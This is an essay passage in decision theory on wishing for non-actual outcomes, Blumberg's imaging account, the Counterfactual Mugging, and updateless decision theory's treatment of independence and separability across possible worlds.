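People who feel regret still care mainly about the actual outcome, and what might have happened only changes how good that outcome is. Other attitudes concern non-actual worlds themselves. Someone who wishes she had become a doctor believes that she didn't, so she is judging a life she is sure isn't hers.

### Wishing for what one believes false

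Blumberg (2021), in *Wishing, Decision Theory, and Two-Dimensional Content*, discusses a woman called Sue who met her insurance broker but forgot to ask about insuring her house. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will burn down, which would cost her $1,000,000. Full insurance would have cost $100. The broker has now gone away for a month, and Sue wishes she had bought the insurance. With utility measured in dollars, the wish makes sense:

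| | Fire (probability 0.001) | No fire (probability 0.999) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue has no insurance | −1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Sue bought insurance | −100 | −100 | −100 |

We can't get the bottom row from Jeffrey's theory, because Sue is certain that she didn't buy insurance, and the theory doesn't define the desirability of a proposition with probability 0. Blumberg adds that stipulating probabilities given that she bought it wouldn't help, because if Sue supposed that she had in fact bought insurance, she would have to conclude that her memory was failing badly, and she doesn't wish for that.

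Blumberg instead uses imaging, which moves the probability of each world that Sue thinks may be actual to the most similar world in which she bought insurance. The 0.001 moves to a world in which the house burns down and the insurer pays, and the 0.999 moves to one in which she has wasted $100. Sue wishes she had bought insurance because the move raises expected utility. This result depends on averaging across worlds, since comparing each world with its counterpart separately would show that insurance would probably have made her slightly worse off.

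Some wishes also depend on which world the wisher takes to be actual. Bill finds his safe open and his silverware gone, and he wishes that the person who robbed him had never robbed anyone. In fact nobody robbed him, because his wife took the silverware to clean it. We can't describe his wish with a single set of worlds, since there is no world in which the person who robbed Bill never robbed anyone. Blumberg uses pairs of worlds instead. If Bill suspects Joe and Steve, we pair the world in which Joe did it with worlds in which Joe never robs anyone, and the world in which Steve did it with worlds in which Steve never robs anyone.

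The pairing can make a difference even when the possibilities stay the same. Suppose Bill also thinks his old laptop is gone, and that one of the two men took it and the other took the silverware. He is pleased about the laptop because he had insured it for more than it was worth. He wishes the man who took the silverware had never robbed anyone, but doesn't wish this about the man who took the laptop. Both thoughts involve the same two possibilities, that Joe never robs anyone and that Steve never does. They differ in which possibility is paired with which of Bill's suspicions.

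Bradley and Stefánsson's lists also combine a candidate for the actual world with worlds that might have been, but they give a utility to the whole list. Blumberg gives utilities to single worlds, and a world has the same utility whether Bill believes in it or only wishes for it. So Bill can have an ordinary utility function. However, Blumberg assumes this function rather than deriving it from Bill's preferences. His rule for using it also seems to attribute too many wishes. Suppose neither of two horses won a race, and you would have received $100 if horse A had won and $50 if horse B had. The rule implies that you wish horse B had won, since $50 is better than nothing. Blumberg accepts that this sounds wrong, because people seem to wish only for what would have been best.

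What someone wishes also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the alternative. In another of Blumberg's examples, a psychologist who predicts Bill's choices very accurately offers him $1,000. She has already put $1,000,000 in his bank account if and only if she predicted he would refuse. Bill accepts and finds no deposit. Refusing would have left him $1,000 poorer if we hold her prediction fixed, but $999,000 richer if we let it change with his choice. Blumberg thinks we can understand Bill's wish that he had refused in either way.

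### Paying on tails

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described a case on the online forum LessWrong in which an agent can act for the sake of a world it knows is not actual. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do in any situation, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

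| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Would refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, and you might even sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you only heard about the game after the coin had landed, and paying now just costs you $100. Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so we can't suppose that a copy of you is collecting the $10,000 in some parallel branch.

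Readers of the post disagreed about whether to pay. Some argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when someone asks. They pointed out that Omega might instead have told you that the coin had landed heads and you had missed $10,000 because you would have refused to pay. Others replied that the coin has already landed tails, so handing over $100 can't raise your chance of getting anything.

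One reader offered a more realistic version of Nesov's case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000, at $100 each, and one of them must win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Most people would probably pay him, but they would also want to keep him as a friend and have him do the same again. Nesov's case leaves out these reasons to pay, and it is much less clear that anyone should pay without them.

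### Choosing a whole policy

Updateless decision theory is the theory that most clearly supports paying. According to LessWrong's entry on *updateless decision theory*, an agent should use its prior beliefs to choose the best policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Under more familiar theories, the agent should use its current beliefs to choose the best action. In Nesov's case, the best policy includes paying on tails, so the updateless agent pays.

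Wei Dai set out an early version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He was thinking about how to design an AI, so he treats the agent as a computer program and each possible world as a program that may run the agent's program as one of its parts. The agent asks how each world would develop if its program gave one answer instead of another. In the mugging, its answer to a request for money affects both the tails world, where it hands over the money, and the heads world, where Omega works out what the agent would have answered.

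Omega doesn't have to be infallible for paying to be the better policy. If being a payer raises by m the probability that Omega predicts payment, the agent gains 0.5 × m × 10,000 on average and loses 0.5 × 100, so paying is better as long as m is greater than 0.01, or one percentage point.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Dai describes an urn with five red balls and five white ones, from which someone draws balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red and is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score gives 1/2 for the first draw. If that ball is red, it gives 4/9 for the next, as an agent who updated its beliefs would. The policy has a separate answer for the case where the first ball is white, and neither answer affects the score in the other case. The two kinds of agent act differently only when the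 response to one observation affects worlds where the agent observes something else.

This can make the original probabilities very important. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and it is No-mega with probability p. Being a payer is then worth (1 − p) × 4,950 and being a refuser is worth p × 10,000, so paying is better only if p is less than about a third. An ordinary agent who has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent can't, because its answer to Omega also determines what it receives in worlds where it meets No-mega instead. It needs a view about how probable such beings were before it met either, and there is no obvious way to form one.

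### Does the agent believe in the other world or care about it?

Write w for the weight that an agent gives to the heads world, with the rest going to the tails world. If utility is proportional to money, the agent should pay when

w × 10,000 > (1 − w) × 100, so w > 1/101.

For a fair coin, the natural value of w is 1/2. But the agent has been told that the coin landed tails, so it no longer assigns heads a probability of 1/2. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 1/2 in the calculation comes from. Someone only hearing about the problem can take it from the fair coin, since for them it might land either way. It is harder to explain what the number means for an agent who knows the result.

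w could be a prior probability. The agent then accepts that the coin landed tails, but thinks it should judge its policy by the probabilities it had before it knew. Or w could be a caring weight, which measures how much the agent cares about what happens in a world, whether or not it believes that world is actual. This agent is certain of tails and cares just as much about how things would have gone on heads. Or the agent might not care about either world in this way. It might think that the right act is the one that scores best by a fixed formula, and w might be a number in that formula.

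These agents disagree about what matters, and only the agent with a caring weight has to reject ethical actualism. Yet with w = 1/2, they would all pay any amount up to $10,000. An agent with w = 0.02 would pay up to about $204, so we could estimate w by raising the price until the agent refuses. But as with Mr. Smith's bets, we couldn't separate the weight of a world from the utility of a dollar there.

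We can't find out what the agent believes by offering it a bet on the coin after it has seen the coin land tails. Suppose we ask it to stake $90 to win $10 if the coin did land tails. The updateless agent will accept, even if it still uses a weight of 1/2 for heads. We make this offer only in the tails world, so accepting gains $10 there and changes nothing in the heads world. An agent who is certain of tails and cares about the heads world accepts for the same reason.

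### Why should worlds add up?

The agent who pays Omega doesn't violate separability, because paying and refusing have different results when the coin lands heads. The agent chooses between policies by maximizing expected utility in the ordinary way.

However, an agent may not have to judge policies by a weighted average over worlds. Dai's agent ranks collections, each of which specifies what happens in every world the agent cares about. Dai says that if the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others, we can represent them by a probability for each world and a utility for what happens there. Otherwise we need a utility for the whole collection. His collections are like Bradley and Stefánsson's lists, except that no entry is singled out as the actual world.

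Dai had raised doubts about independence two months earlier, in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). He found the axiom reasonable when an agent is unsure which world is actual, since only one of them is. But an agent can also be unsure where it is within a world. Suppose someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons:

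- Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A.
- Button B gives whoever presses it vaccine B.
- Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy.

You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. If exactly one of the vaccines works and you don't know which, you should press C, and your copy will reason the same way. But we can't assign a utility to "I get vaccine A", because you would want A if your copy got B, and B if your copy got A. We can assign utilities to outcomes for both of you together, such as "both get vaccine A". Dai notes that the decision then doesn't depend on the probability that you are the original.

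Nesov replied that the same is true of every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose one agent will exist if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Each can produce either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit if both help themselves, or one and a half if each can count on the other to help. This is a reason for an agent in one world to consider what happens in another, but it isn't a reason to reject independence, because Nesov's comparison uses ordinary averages and both agents could be expected utility maximizers.

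### One choice under one prior

Contributors to the forum have since argued about whether an updateless agent has to satisfy independence. Sceptics point out that an ordinary agent makes many choices, with many different probabilities, and that independence keeps these choices consistent with one another. An updateless agent chooses only once, when it picks a policy. Its prior fixes the probability of each world, and its policy affects only what happens within each world. It never has to choose between lotteries that give the worlds other probabilities, so the sceptics think independence has nothing to constrain.

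They also think that the usual argument for independence proves too much. According to that argument, we should ignore a prize that two gambles share, because we can no longer get it by the time our choice makes a difference. But someone who always ignores what they can no longer get will ignore the heads world after the coin lands tails, and so will refuse to pay Omega.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared prize is the same whichever gamble we choose, while the $10,000 on heads depends on the agent's answer on tails. An expected utility maximizer who chooses between policies can ignore the shared prize and still count the $10,000. The sceptics are right that such an agent can't defend independence with Samuelson's argument that a prize nobody receives can't matter. But it doesn't follow that the agent should violate independence. The partisan hospital director's preferences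 were separable even though she cared about the side of the coin that didn't come up.

Defenders of independence have an argument that doesn't depend on how many choices the agent makes. They see the axioms as describing what it takes to steer the world in a consistent direction. Suppose you can bet on heads for $10,000 or on tails for $100, and there is a 3% chance that the organizer will cancel the bet and send you a book instead. Heads is better if the bet goes ahead, and your choice makes no difference if it's canceled. Preferring tails because of the book would be hard to understand, even if you made only this one choice.

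Another reply is to ask how the agent would rank lotteries it will never face. If it ranks all of them and its ranking satisfies the axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives it a utility function. The sceptics answer that an agent with a fixed prior has no reason to make its preferences consistent with those it would have had under a different prior. This seems right if the agent has to solve only one problem. It is less convincing when a designer does not know which problem the agent will face and so needs a rule that works for many priors.

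Even with a fixed prior, the agent may also face more than one set of probabilities, contrary to what the sceptics claim. Dai's agent can't work out all the consequences of its answer, because it may not fully understand how Omega predicts or how the other programs run. So it has a different probability distribution over whole collections of worlds for each answer. These distributions are lotteries in the ordinary sense, and the agent has to choose between them. Dai tells it to maximize expected utility, but he calls this a placeholder until someone finds out how to deal with uncertainty about mathematics.

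### Success in at least one world

Both sides of this dispute are partly right, as Dai's vaccine example shows when applied to possible worlds. Suppose an agent wants its project to succeed in at least one of two worlds, heads and tails, and doesn't care whether it succeeds in both.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Utility of the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | success | success | 1 |
| Heads only | success | failure | 1 |
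| Tails only | failure | success | 1 |
| Neither | failure | failure | 0 |

No weighted sum over worlds represents this ranking. Let t be the amount that success on tails adds to the weighted sum. The agent finds "both" and "heads only" equally good, and they differ only on tails, so t must be 0. But it prefers "tails only" to "neither", which also differ only on tails, so t must be greater than 0. We have assumed nothing about the weights or the utilities within each world, so changing them can't help.

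The preferences therefore violate separability, even though the agent has only one prior. The sceptics are right that a single choice wouldn't show this. If the agent chose "heads only" from the four policies, we could represent it as caring only about the heads world. But its ranking of all four policies can't be represented as a sum of values for each world, so separability does rule out some preferences.

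The agent can also steer in a consistent direction. Suppose it has to choose between two plans whose results it can't fully predict:

- The safe plan is certain to succeed in exactly one of the worlds.
- The bold plan has a 0.6 probability of succeeding in both worlds and a 0.4 probability of succeeding in neither.

The agent's expected utility is 1 for the safe plan and 0.6 for the bold one, so it chooses the safe plan. An agent that added up successes over the two worlds would expect 1 from the safe plan and 1.2 from the bold one, so it would choose the bold plan. Both agents satisfy independence when they rank lotteries over whole collections, so by the theorem each has a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. An agent can need a utility function to steer consistently, as the defenders say, but this function doesn't have to be a sum over worlds.

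In less extreme cases, we may need lotteries to see that the agent's utility is not a sum across worlds. Suppose another agent thinks success in both worlds is a little better than success in one. It finds success in exactly one world, whichever it is, as good as a plan with a 0.8 probability of succeeding in both and a 0.2 probability of succeeding in neither. Its utilities are 1 for both, 0.8 for either one alone, and 0 for neither. If we knew only that it ranks both above one and one above neither, we could represent it as adding up successes, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Its preferences over lotteries rule this out, because the first success adds 0.8 and the second adds only 0.2.

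The agent that wants at least one success has no weights to interpret. It ranks the policies the same way whether heads had a probability of 0.5 or 0.01, which should make us suspicious of its objective if only one of the worlds is real. If the coin was fair, the safe plan has a 0.5 chance of success in the actual world and the bold plan has a 0.6 chance, so an agent that cares only about the actual world should choose the bold plan. The agent that wants at least one success chooses the safe plan because it counts a success in a world that may not exist as fully as an actual one.

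The agent's behaviour is even stranger once it knows how the coin landed. Suppose it has adopted "heads only", and the coin lands tails. The project will fail in the only real world unless the agent spends a dollar to save it. If the agent minds spending the dollar at all, it will refuse, because the project would have succeeded on heads. The payer in Nesov's case at least gives up $100 for the sake of $10,000 in the outcome that didn't happen, but this agent gives up its whole project to keep a dollar. The same attitude makes sense in the case of the two copies, because whichever copy gets the working vaccine is a real person.
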